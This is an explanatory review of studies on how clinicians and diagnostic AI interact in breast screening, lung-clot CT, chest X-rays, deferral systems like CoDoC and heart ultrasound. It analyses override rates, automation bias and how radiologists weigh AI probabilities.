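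These rules rely on thresholds set in advance, unlike algorithms that learn when to defer to a clinician. A threshold may not suit every clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, and found that the scores had shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating. Under ScreenTrustCAD's rule, such a shift could send too many or too few cases to the consensus meeting. EU law will require hospitals to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so those instructions would need to cover recalibration as well.

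### When the AI and the radiologist both miss a cancer

A rule for disagreements cannot help find a cancer that the AI and all the radiologists miss. In PRAIM, a cancer missed by the AI and one radiologist can still be found the same week, because another radiologist also reads the images. ScreenTrustCAD had this protection too, but a programme that adopted its combination of the AI with one radiologist would not.

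In MASAI's safety analysis, 92% of the 39,996 women in the AI group had scores of 1 to 9 and therefore already had only a single reader. If that reader missed a cancer, it would be found only when the woman developed symptoms or attended her next screening, 18 months to two years later. In Britain, where women are screened every three years, the wait could be longer. The trial's interval cancer result is reassuring because it includes such misses and showed no sign that they had become more common overall.

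Some interval cancers could not be detected under any reading protocol. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and, even in hindsight, found no visible sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%). Others might have been detectable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the AI had given its highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, but also to many healthy women.

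Lång told Allegretto that her team is reviewing MASAI's interval cancers to determine which were visible. The review could separate cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed from those that the AI flagged and a radiologist dismissed. The team is also running the AI on the control group's images, which will show how radiologists judged high-risk and low-risk examinations without a score to influence them.

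In breast screening, sending a random sample of negative results to another expert would find very few missed cancers. The same check would suit a retinal clinic, since about one in 23 negative results in the retinal trial was wrong. In MASAI, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found, and the cancers they missed were presumably rarer still. A screening programme can learn more by matching its records with a cancer registry, provided it has kept each radiologist's verdict and the AI score.

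## Lung clots on CT: radiologists overriding AI in one hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies how often radiologists overrode AI software in ordinary care when reading scans for suspected lung clots. The data come from a large academic hospital system in the United States that kept both the AI result and the radiologist's report. They cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, with reports signed by 389 radiologists. Eight sites adopted the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, and 53,880 of the scans have an AI result.

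Radiologists use the scans to look for *pulmonary embolism*, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30% of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10% of treated ones. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, which can cause bleeding, so wrongly diagnosing a clot can also harm the patient. An injected dye makes the blood vessels look white on CT, and the radiologist searches hundreds of images for dark areas where a clot blocks the flow. The study covers only scans that doctors ordered because they suspected a clot.

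### An orange alert or a grey indicator

The software gives a yes or no answer for each scan. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert. The alert includes a preview of the key image, with a heat map over the suspicious area. If it detects nothing, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey indicator.

A triage device is meant to move scans up a queue, and its label leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. In this hospital system, however, the alert rarely came early enough to affect the queue. The median radiologist had already opened 99.7% of cases when it arrived. So the AI worked mostly as a concurrent reader whose result arrived partway through the radiologist's reading. The records don't show whether the radiologist had barely started or had already reached a conclusion by then.

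The software analyses only the images, without any clinician's opinion as input. The radiologist who signs the report makes the final diagnosis. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't describe any rule for resolving disagreements or any training in how to use the software. Residents or fellows write some of the preliminary readings. If a resident agreed with the software's flag but the signing radiologist didn't, the study would count only the final diagnosis.

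The researchers used natural language processing, software that extracts information from text, to find that diagnosis in the written reports. They give no error rate for this step, which is a problem because real disagreement is rare. If the software misread 1% of reports at random, it would create about 530 false disagreements, and the study found only about 1,780 disagreements in all. The software also has to classify hedged reports, such as one saying the images are too blurred to exclude a small clot, as either positive or negative.

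### How often radiologists overrode the AI

The paper gives the results as percentages of the 53,880 scans, which correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 4,806 | 938 | 5,744 |
| AI did not | 846 | 47,290 | 48,136 |
| Total | 5,652 | 48,228 | 53,880 |

Radiologists overrode the AI in 1,784 cases, or 3.3% of scans. They rejected 16% of its flags and 2% of its negative results.

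The paper's main figures for radiologists' agreement with the AI are 84% when it flags a clot and 97% when it doesn't. These are averages over radiologists, so someone who read seven scans counts as much as someone who read a thousand. Per scan, the figures are 83.7% and 98.2%.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily than flags, but the table suggests that it arises because the AI gives more than eight times as many negative results as flags. The two kinds of override are about equally common (938 and 846), so overrides are a much smaller percentage of the negative results. The same gap appears in how often the AI agreed with the radiologists. It flagged 85% of the scans on which they diagnosed a clot and gave a negative result for 98% of the others. The AI had no access to the radiologists' opinions, so this gap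 can't be due to its accepting some of them more readily.

The hospital system had no record of what radiologists thought before the AI's alert, so the 4,806 diagnoses they shared with the AI cannot be used to work out how often it changed their minds.

### Why did rejections fall?

In the first year after the rollout began, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. Throughout, they diagnosed clots in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI hadn't flagged.

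Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have gradually stopped checking them, which would be automation bias. The rejection rate could be the same under either explanation, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans each year, and 90 of those patients have a clot.

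| | False flags rejected (of 10) | Real clots rejected (of 90) | Flags rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9 | 21 | 30 | 78 |
| Second year, after learning | 9 | 3 | 12 | 96 |
| Second year, with automation bias | 2 | 10 | 12 | 82 |

The radiologists reject 12 flags in both versions of the second year. In the version with automation bias, they now accept eight false flags instead of one, so seven more healthy patients get blood thinners. They still make more correct decisions than in the first year, because deferring to the AI usually gives the right answer. Better overall accuracy would therefore not rule out automation bias.

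If radiologists had come to defer to the AI in general, they should also have overridden fewer of its negative results. On average they didn't, which is weak evidence against automation bias. But that override rate was already so low that it had little room to fall. A grey indicator is also much easier to ignore than an orange alert, so the grey one may never have had much influence.

The number of diagnoses is another check. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans. If that share was the same every year, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would have added about two diagnoses per 100 scans to the usual ten or so. The paper reports no discernible change in the diagnosis rate, which averaged 10.1% before the AI and 10.3% afterwards. One possible reason is that the software flagged fewer scans over time, for example because it produced fewer false alarms. In that case, the flags would have changed more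 than the radiologists did. According to the paper, the core functions stayed the same while the interface improved, but it doesn't give the share of scans flagged each year, which would largely settle the question.

The fall may also partly reflect changes in which hospitals and radiologists were in the average. The researchers counted years from the first rollout in 2019 and gave each site equal weight. Three sites had the software almost from the start, a fourth joined in July 2020, near the end of the first year, and others joined during the second. Radiologists also joined and left. The pandemic began during the first year, which could have changed the mix of patients.

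The study lacks two kinds of data needed to separate learning from automation bias. The first is an independent check of the AI's flags. A panel of chest radiologists could re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year, including those where radiologists had accepted the flag, without seeing the AI result or the original report. A rise in the share of false flags that radiologists accepted would suggest automation bias, whereas a level share would suggest learning if radiologists also rejected fewer real clots. The hospital could do this now if it still has the images.

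The other is the radiologist's judgement before the alert. The software could hold back its alert on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had entered a provisional diagnosis, as PRAIM's safety net did in breast screening. This would delay some urgent alerts by a few minutes, but most radiologists here had the scan open before the alert. It would show how many clots radiologists found unaided, and whether that number was falling.

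Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill and patients' health, using the staggered rollout and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. The estimates could show whether the software helped overall, but not which overrides were right.

### Differences between radiologists

According to the paper, some radiologists reject half of the AI's flags while others accept nearly all of them. In the fifth year, the radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 50%, up from a low of 30% in the second year. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero.

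Much of this spread could be chance. The 44 radiologists who read the fewest scans read 300 between them, or about 32 flags for the whole group. A radiologist who gets two flags can only reject none, half or all of them. If every radiologist had a 12% chance of rejecting each flag, 23% of those with two flags would still reject at least half, and 53% of those with five flags would reject none. A median of zero is therefore unsurprising when many radiologists see only a few flags a year. To measure real differences, the researchers would have to look at the spread among the busiest 42 radiologists, who read 77% of the scans.

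Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's flags and male radiologists 18.0%, but the researchers compared several characteristics, so this difference could still be due to chance. Years since medical school had no clear relationship with agreement with the AI. Radiologists with more than 20 years' experience rejected the most flags (19.4%) and those with six to ten years the fewest (12.8%), but differences this large could easily arise by chance.

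The system also logged whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call this engagement and divided radiologists into four groups:

| Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 19.1% |
| 17.8% | 12.3% |
| 26.3% | 9.1% |
| 44.5% | 19.2% |

They suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypass the alerts and rely on their own judgement, while the most engaged examine the evidence and find reasons to reject it. This is plausible, but the causation could run the other way, because a radiologist who already doubts a flag has more reason to look at the preview. She could also check the area carefully on the full scan without using the preview, and she would appear disengaged in the log. The log also lists the same hover time, one minute, for every radiologist, so it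 can't be used to distinguish a glance from a careful look.

The third group's radiologists agree with the AI most often, but nobody knows whether they are right more often. It is therefore unclear whether a hospital should aim for their behaviour, which the paper describes as a possible "sweet spot".

### What the second scans can and can't settle

The nearest thing in the study to a reference standard is a second scan. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. The percentages in the paper fit about 48 returning patients for whom only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot and about 26 for whom only the AI had flagged one. (The caption to the chart of these results says that 4,095 patients returned, so the real groups may be larger.)

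| First scan | Patients | Second scan: neither finds a clot | Both find a clot | Only the radiologist does | Only the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 48 | 26 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Only the AI found a clot | 26 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

In 54% of these patients (the first row), neither the second radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan. This doesn't necessarily mean the first radiologist was wrong, because her diagnosis would normally lead to treatment, and a treated clot can shrink or disappear within weeks. We would expect a clear second scan if she was right and the blood thinner worked, and also if there had never been a clot.

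A repeat scan is an unreliable test of whether the first reading was right. When the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of the patients who returned, which does not mean that they had been wrong about the other 64%.

A second scan is somewhat more informative after a rejected flag, because the radiologist's report gave the patient's doctor no reason to start treatment. In 8 of the 26 cases, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan. The radiologist had probably wrongly dismissed some of these clots, though others could have formed between scans. The 17 clear scans suggest that many of the flags were false, but small clots sometimes dissolve without treatment.

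Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues emphasise that 31% of the diagnoses made only by radiologists persisted on the second scan, compared with none of the flags raised only by the AI. This is weak evidence that the radiologists were right, because the second radiologist can usually read the first one's report, which makes it easier to repeat the diagnosis, and the same software may miss the same clot twice. For one of the AI's flags to persist, a second radiologist would also have had to reject the AI's finding on the second scan, and finding no such cases means little with only 26 patients.

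Patients who return are also unusual, because doctors order a second scan when someone is still breathless, has got worse or had an unclear first result. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, 9.4% of patients returned, compared with 3.5% when neither the radiologist nor the AI had found one. Patients who died at home or went to another hospital are missing from the data.

Mortality is also a poor basis for saying that the software was safe. Deaths within 30 days of the first scan rose from 4.3% to 5.1% in the paper's table, a difference of more than five standard errors, although the paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. Deaths within a year barely changed. The period with AI included the pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients, so the rise doesn't show that the software caused harm.

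So the study can't show how many of the 1,784 overrides were right. Its records of blood thinner orders, bleeding and readmissions may already contain some better evidence. If a patient with a rejected flag received no treatment and stayed well for three months, the rejection was probably right, or at least harmless. For patients whom only the radiologist diagnosed, treatment again makes outcomes hard to interpret, so an expert panel would be a better judge.

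### When the AI's result stays in the file

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention a third reason why rejections may have fallen. Radiologists may accept flags to protect themselves and their hospital from liability, whatever they think of the software. Like the thyroid specialist in the earlier example, a radiologist may be legally safer accepting a warning, because if she rejects it and the patient dies of a clot, a lawyer could use the alert against her.

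In a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) tested whether keeping AI findings in the patient's file influences radiologists. Watts, an imaging professional who founded an AI company, describes the experiment in a commentary. The researchers told one group of radiologists that the AI's findings would stay in the file permanently. They told another group that the findings would disappear if the radiologist disagreed with them. Wrong AI results misled the second group significantly less often.

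If the same thing happens with lung clots, a hospital could reduce the number of wrongly accepted flags without changing the software or the training. But the result comes from cases in which the AI was wrong. Deletion might also make it easier to dismiss a correct flag, and because lung clots kill nearly a third of untreated patients, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit. A study of lung clots would have to count both wrongly accepted and wrongly dismissed flags.

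Watts favours deletion, and once advised a group of 19 hospitals not to store the software's marks on mammograms. A story from an Israeli health conference, reported in ynet's *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI*, supports him. A woman had a brain scan at Hadassah hospital and later saw at home, on the patient portal, that the AI had detected an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. She couldn't reach anyone by phone and rushed to another hospital's emergency room, where she learned it was a false alarm.

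Deleting rejected flags would have made the lung clot study impossible, because a hospital that discards them can't find out whether its radiologists were right to reject them. In the European Union, hospitals will also have to keep the logs of such devices for at least six months. A compromise would be to keep the AI's result out of the patient's file and store it in a separate log for quality checks. How well this would work depends partly on whether a court could demand the log, because a radiologist who expects to see it at trial may behave as if it were in the file.

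The bias might also be easier to reduce by changing the display. Watts reports that when the AI in Bernstein and colleagues' study drew a box around its finding, radiologists performed better, even when the finding was wrong. He suggests it's easier to rule out a tumour in one marked spot than somewhere in a whole lobe of the lung. The heat map on the orange alert may help in the same way.

California now requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). Such a rule should stop a hospital from ordering radiologists to accept the AI's flags, but it doesn't obviously help a radiologist whose patient sues her over a flag she rejected.

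### Who checks the overrides?

Few hospitals seem to have an organised way of learning from such disagreements. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after it went live.

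Yesil goes too far in writing that human oversight "vanishes" at that point. Radiologists who use such software still check its results on each patient, and a hospital may have a monitoring committee that a published study doesn't mention. But the 12 studies show no sign that anyone collected those individual judgements and acted on them.

Patients mostly can't see which AI tools a hospital uses, so they are less likely to report harm from them (Duke-Margolis, 2026). The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the things to monitor after deployment. In the lung clot study, such monitoring would have shown rejections falling from 30% to 12%, which a manager could easily have reported as growing confidence in a good product.

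The 1,784 overrides over five years come to about one a day across the hospital system, so checking them would not take many people. A second radiologist could review each one within a day or so, while there was still time to change the patient's treatment. She should also review a random sample of the flags that her colleagues accepted, roughly 960 a year, because accepted false alarms are not recorded as overrides.

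## Chest X-rays: how radiologists weigh an AI probability against their own

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' hospital records show how often radiologists overrode the lung clot AI, but not what the radiologists thought before seeing its alert. An experiment can record that initial judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read stored chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The August 2026 version estimates how far the radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's and how far they should have moved them.

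### The experiment

The X-rays came from 324 patients in Stanford University's healthcare system. Depending on the experimental condition, radiologists saw the image alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image, so neither the history nor the radiologist's opinion affects its output.

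For each possible finding, radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The slider records changes that a yes-or-no answer could miss, such as a move from 20% to 40%. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that can be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart or the central part of the chest.

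| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it |

Only designs 2 and 3 give the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI.

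About 60% of the radiologists had used radiology AI before. All of them received instructions, a video, figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to pass a comprehension quiz. The experiment had no arbitration, so whatever a radiologist entered after seeing the AI's probability was final.

Accuracy here means agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, who read every X-ray together with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues chose this reference standard because many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly when they already suspect a problem.

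### A more accurate AI that didn't help on average

Agarwal and colleagues compare accuracy using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating patients with a finding from those without. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists.

That ranking depends heavily on the reference standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists. The second standard may be worse, because it probably favours radiologists who read like their colleagues. Even so, the discrepancy makes the finding that the AI is better than most radiologists less secure. Showing radiologists the AI's output had similar effects under both standards.

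When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. They were also about 4% slower. The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4.0%.

The average effect was flat because the AI improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave one in the middle of the range. The AI also improved accuracy when radiologists had been unsure, and reduced it when they had been confident that nothing was there.

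Someone who combines information correctly won't do worse on average when given more of it, because she can ignore whatever is useless. The losses therefore suggest that the radiologists were combining the AI's probability with their own incorrectly.

### How far should a radiologist move?

Bayes' rule gives the correct change in a probability after new evidence. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

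odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common the evidence is in patients with the disease than in patients without it.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, so the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The AI then gives an output that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If this evidence is independent of the evidence she used, the new odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the probability is 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%.

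A radiologist who gives the AI half the weight she should multiplies her prior odds by 3, the square root of the likelihood ratio. Her odds become 0.75, a probability of about 43%. If she diagnoses pneumonia only above 50%, she overrides the AI when its result should have changed her diagnosis.

Agarwal and colleagues describe such errors with two weights, *b* for the AI's evidence and *d* for the radiologist's own opinion:

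log(odds after) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(odds before)

Both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect if *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias if *b* is larger. These definitions compare the weights given to the two opinions, so they can apply even when the final diagnosis doesn't change.

In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would move from 20% to only about 34%.

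But underweighting can't explain why the AI made some radiologists' diagnoses worse. A radiologist whose only error is to adjust her probability too little still adjusts it in the right direction. Any diagnosis she changes is one that the full adjustment would also have changed, so underweighting can reduce the AI's benefit but can't make the AI harmful.

### When both react to the same shadow

The 69% figure assumes that the radiologist's estimate and the AI's output are independent evidence, but both are based on the same image. Her 20% estimate may be partly due to a faint shadow in the lung. If the AI's output also reflects that shadow, multiplying her odds by 9 counts the shadow twice.

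The correct likelihood ratio compares patients who would already have looked the same to her. Among patients with this shadow, how much more common is the AI's output in those who have pneumonia? The answer depends on what the AI has picked up besides the shadow:

| What the AI's output adds | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 9 | 69% |
| The same shadow and a little more | 2 | 33% |
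| Only the same shadow | 1 | 20% |

A radiologist who gives half weight to a ratio of 9 ends up at 43% in every row. This is too low in the first row and too high in the other two, so she can underweight the AI in general and still overreact to it in a particular case.

Seeing the AI's probability can even lead a radiologist to change her own in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a 30% probability of airspace opacity. If she has noticed a shadow for which the AI usually gives 60%, the lower output is a reason to lower her own probability. She may raise it instead, because the specialists found the two main findings in only about 15% of readings on average, which makes 30% look high. Agarwal and colleagues observed this kind of mistake when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. Seeing it raised the radiologists' probabilities on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered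 them.

They call the error *signal dependence neglect*, and tested it by sorting readings according to what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent:

| Treating the AI as independent would give | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The right direction, and no more than the correct change | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
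| The right direction, but too large a change | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| The wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by their shares, the three effects almost cancel, which fits the flat average.

The evidence for this second error is less direct than the evidence that the AI failed to help. Nobody can observe the correct update, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated it with a machine-learning model, treating the radiologists' reported probabilities as a full record of what they saw in the image. If a radiologist noticed something those probabilities didn't reflect, the estimated overlap with the AI would be wrong. They also did not preregister this part of the analysis. Still, a model could reproduce the losses with both errors but not with underweighting alone.

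### Which radiologists gained more?

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for traits associated with improvement in the same 227 radiologists. His analysis covered all 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction, and average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

The two traits were accuracy without help and *calibration*, which Martin measured as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy. Someone who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time has no gap.

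Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more from the AI. Among those with similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more. This makes sense, because a radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong can better judge when to rely on the AI. But the calibration result is fragile. It narrowly lost statistical significance when Martin gave each radiologist equal weight, and it was clearly not significant with another common measure of calibration. It is too weak to decide who should be allowed to use the software.

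### Why give the case to one or the other?

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should decide each case, given the AI's probability. The options were the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, assisted radiologists did better than unassisted ones, but the AI alone did better still and took no radiologist time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Assistance was therefore the best option in few cases.

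The split of cases between the AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, if a radiologist's reading cost $10 and a miss cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If a miss was costly enough, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. The second result is more relevant to hospitals because a missed pneumonia presumably costs far more than $100.

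The conclusion assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes, which is the strongest reason to doubt it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. Training might help them do this, and so might a display that shows what the AI has found beyond the obvious shadow. The experiment tested neither, and its radiologists had only a short introduction to this AI.

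Software could also combine the two probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the radiologist's unaided probability and the AI's, and it reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Fitting the formula to past cases accounts for how much the two opinions overlap, so the radiologist doesn't have to judge this herself. Her probability would become an input to the system, and a much simpler one than the written reasoning that language models can read. However, radiologists might report different probabilities once they knew a formula would adjust them.

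Radiologists may also behave differently under the proposed split. A radiologist who receives only cases that were difficult for the AI will learn to expect difficult cases, and may start to see disease more often. The radiologists in the experiment read an ordinary mix of cases.

The analysis also treats one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show dozens. If the AI alone rules out airspace opacity, a radiologist still has to check the same image for a broken rib or a tumour, so the hospital saves little of the radiologist's time. The split makes most sense when the referring doctor has a single question.

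### CoDoC: learning when to defer

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns a similar rule from stored cases. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described it, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in July 2023.

Each stored case includes the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the result of an independent test, such as a biopsy. CoDoC uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians were right more often at each score. For example, if clinicians had been right on 80% of mammograms with scores near 0.5 and the AI on 60%, CoDoC would send new mammograms with such scores to clinicians. If the AI had been right more often at scores near zero, CoDoC would use the AI's decision for new mammograms with those scores.

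Few patients have the disease. The training data for the breast cancer version contained 243 cancers among 12,169 cases, so a handful of patients could determine the rule at any one score by chance. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

CoDoC is trained partly on clinicians' past decisions, but for a new patient it uses only the AI's score. If it defers to clinicians, they read the image without the AI. Otherwise, the AI acts autonomously for that patient. Only one of them gives an answer for each patient, so they never disagree and neither can catch the other's mistakes.

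Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the stored mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to give fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC required about 1.4 fewer human readings per woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same detection rate. The reduction calculated from the table is about 20% (from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%), so the 25% figure presumably comes from a different setting.

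In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false positives with three of five commercial AI products. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have achieved a significant improvement with the other two. Such a rule works only if one can tell from the score when the AI is likely to be wrong.

Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC as research in a "hypothetical medical setting", which is fair because the clinicians in the data had read every case in the normal way. The tests don't show how clinicians would read if they received only the deferred cases. The rule would also need regular checks, because a shift in the AI's scores, like the one at the British mammography sites, could send the wrong cases to clinicians.

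### Do clinicians know something the algorithm doesn't?

Deferring to clinicians is worthwhile only if they have information the AI lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the AI's doesn't show whether they do, because a doctor can be less accurate overall and still notice things the software has no access to. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such information.

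They applied it to patients who came to an emergency department with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine inputs to estimate who needs hospital care. The doctors decided whom to admit, and the researchers also had a measure of who, in retrospect, should have been admitted. The test works like this:

1. Pair up patients whose nine inputs are identical or nearly so.
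2. Count the doctors' errors across all the pairs.
3. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times.

If the doctors use no information beyond the nine inputs, swapping their decisions between two patients with matching inputs should not change the number of errors on average. If their real decisions produce fewer errors than almost all the swapped versions, the doctors must be using other information.

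A pair can change the count only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed admission. Suppose there are ten such pairs and the doctors admitted the right patient in eight. Choosing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5.5% of the time, so this result would be suggestive but not strong evidence.

With the real patients, Alur and colleagues found strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from the score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. The doctors might have learned it by talking to the patient, for example. Automating the decision because of the score's accuracy would lose that information.

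The test shows that useful information exists, but not which decisions contain it or how to combine it with the score. Its result also depends on the judgement of who should have been admitted. Hospital patients get more tests and treatment than patients at home, and if this made their admission look more justified afterwards, the doctors would seem to know more than they did. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) addresses how to combine the two, using the idea of patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart.

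### How typical are the chest X-ray results?

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies found that people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. These human-AI pairs tended to lose accuracy when the AI alone was better than the person, according to the summary in *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The chest X-ray experiment fits this pattern.

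Comparing doctors who use AI with whichever does better alone, the doctors or the AI, is a demanding test. A hospital that will keep its doctors in any case needs to know whether they do better with the AI than without it. Doctors can improve with the AI even when the AI alone would do better still.

Chen and colleagues' own experiment is an example. They tested RareLens, which combines the output of several language models to recognise and manage rare diseases, with 23 physicians from 10 hospitals. The test used 1,287 stored cases, 371 of which involved rare diseases. A rare case counted as a success only if every step was correct, from the first suspicion to the prognosis. RareLens alone succeeded in 21.3% of rare cases, physicians with RareLens in 10.0%, and physicians without it in 0.8%.

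The physicians recorded their own assessment before seeing the output, so RareLens was a second reader. In the first step, deciding whether a patient might have a rare disease, with its help they corrected 49.8% of their wrong answers but changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. Automation neglect may explain some of the errors they kept, but RareLens was sometimes wrong too, so a physician who kept a wrong answer had not necessarily ignored good advice.

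Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians might benefit more if the AI helped to gather information from the start, before they had settled on a diagnosis. That could make them less attached to a first guess. But they would no longer form a judgement without the AI, so a hospital that adopted this approach should still have physicians assess a sample of cases alone.

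## Heart ultrasound reports: counting corrections and asking cardiologists what they do

A sonographer, the specialist who usually takes heart ultrasound images, often makes the first measurement for the cardiologist's report. The sonographer traces the edge of the left ventricle to calculate its *ejection fraction*, the share of its blood that it pumps out with each beat. The cardiologist then checks the tracing and corrects it if necessary. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could do the first tracing instead.

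### A trial that counted corrections

The trial used stored scans from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Sonographers could not trace the ventricle in 274 of 3,769 scans, so the researchers excluded those and randomly assigned each of the other 3,495 either the AI's tracing or the sonographer's. One of ten cardiologists then received the whole scan with the assigned tracing and could adjust the tracing.

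The cardiologist's version was final, with no arbitration. The AI analysed only the ultrasound videos and received no clinician's opinion. The ten cardiologists were all board-certified in echocardiography and had practised for an average of almost 13 years.

The primary endpoint was the share of scans with a "substantial change", meaning that the cardiologist's final ejection fraction differed from the first by more than 5 percentage points. For example, a change from 50% to 44% would count.

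| | AI measured first | Sonographer measured first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the result by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Cardiologist changed the result at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Change crossed 35%, a threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Cardiologist's median time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Average distance between the final result and an earlier cardiologist's | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

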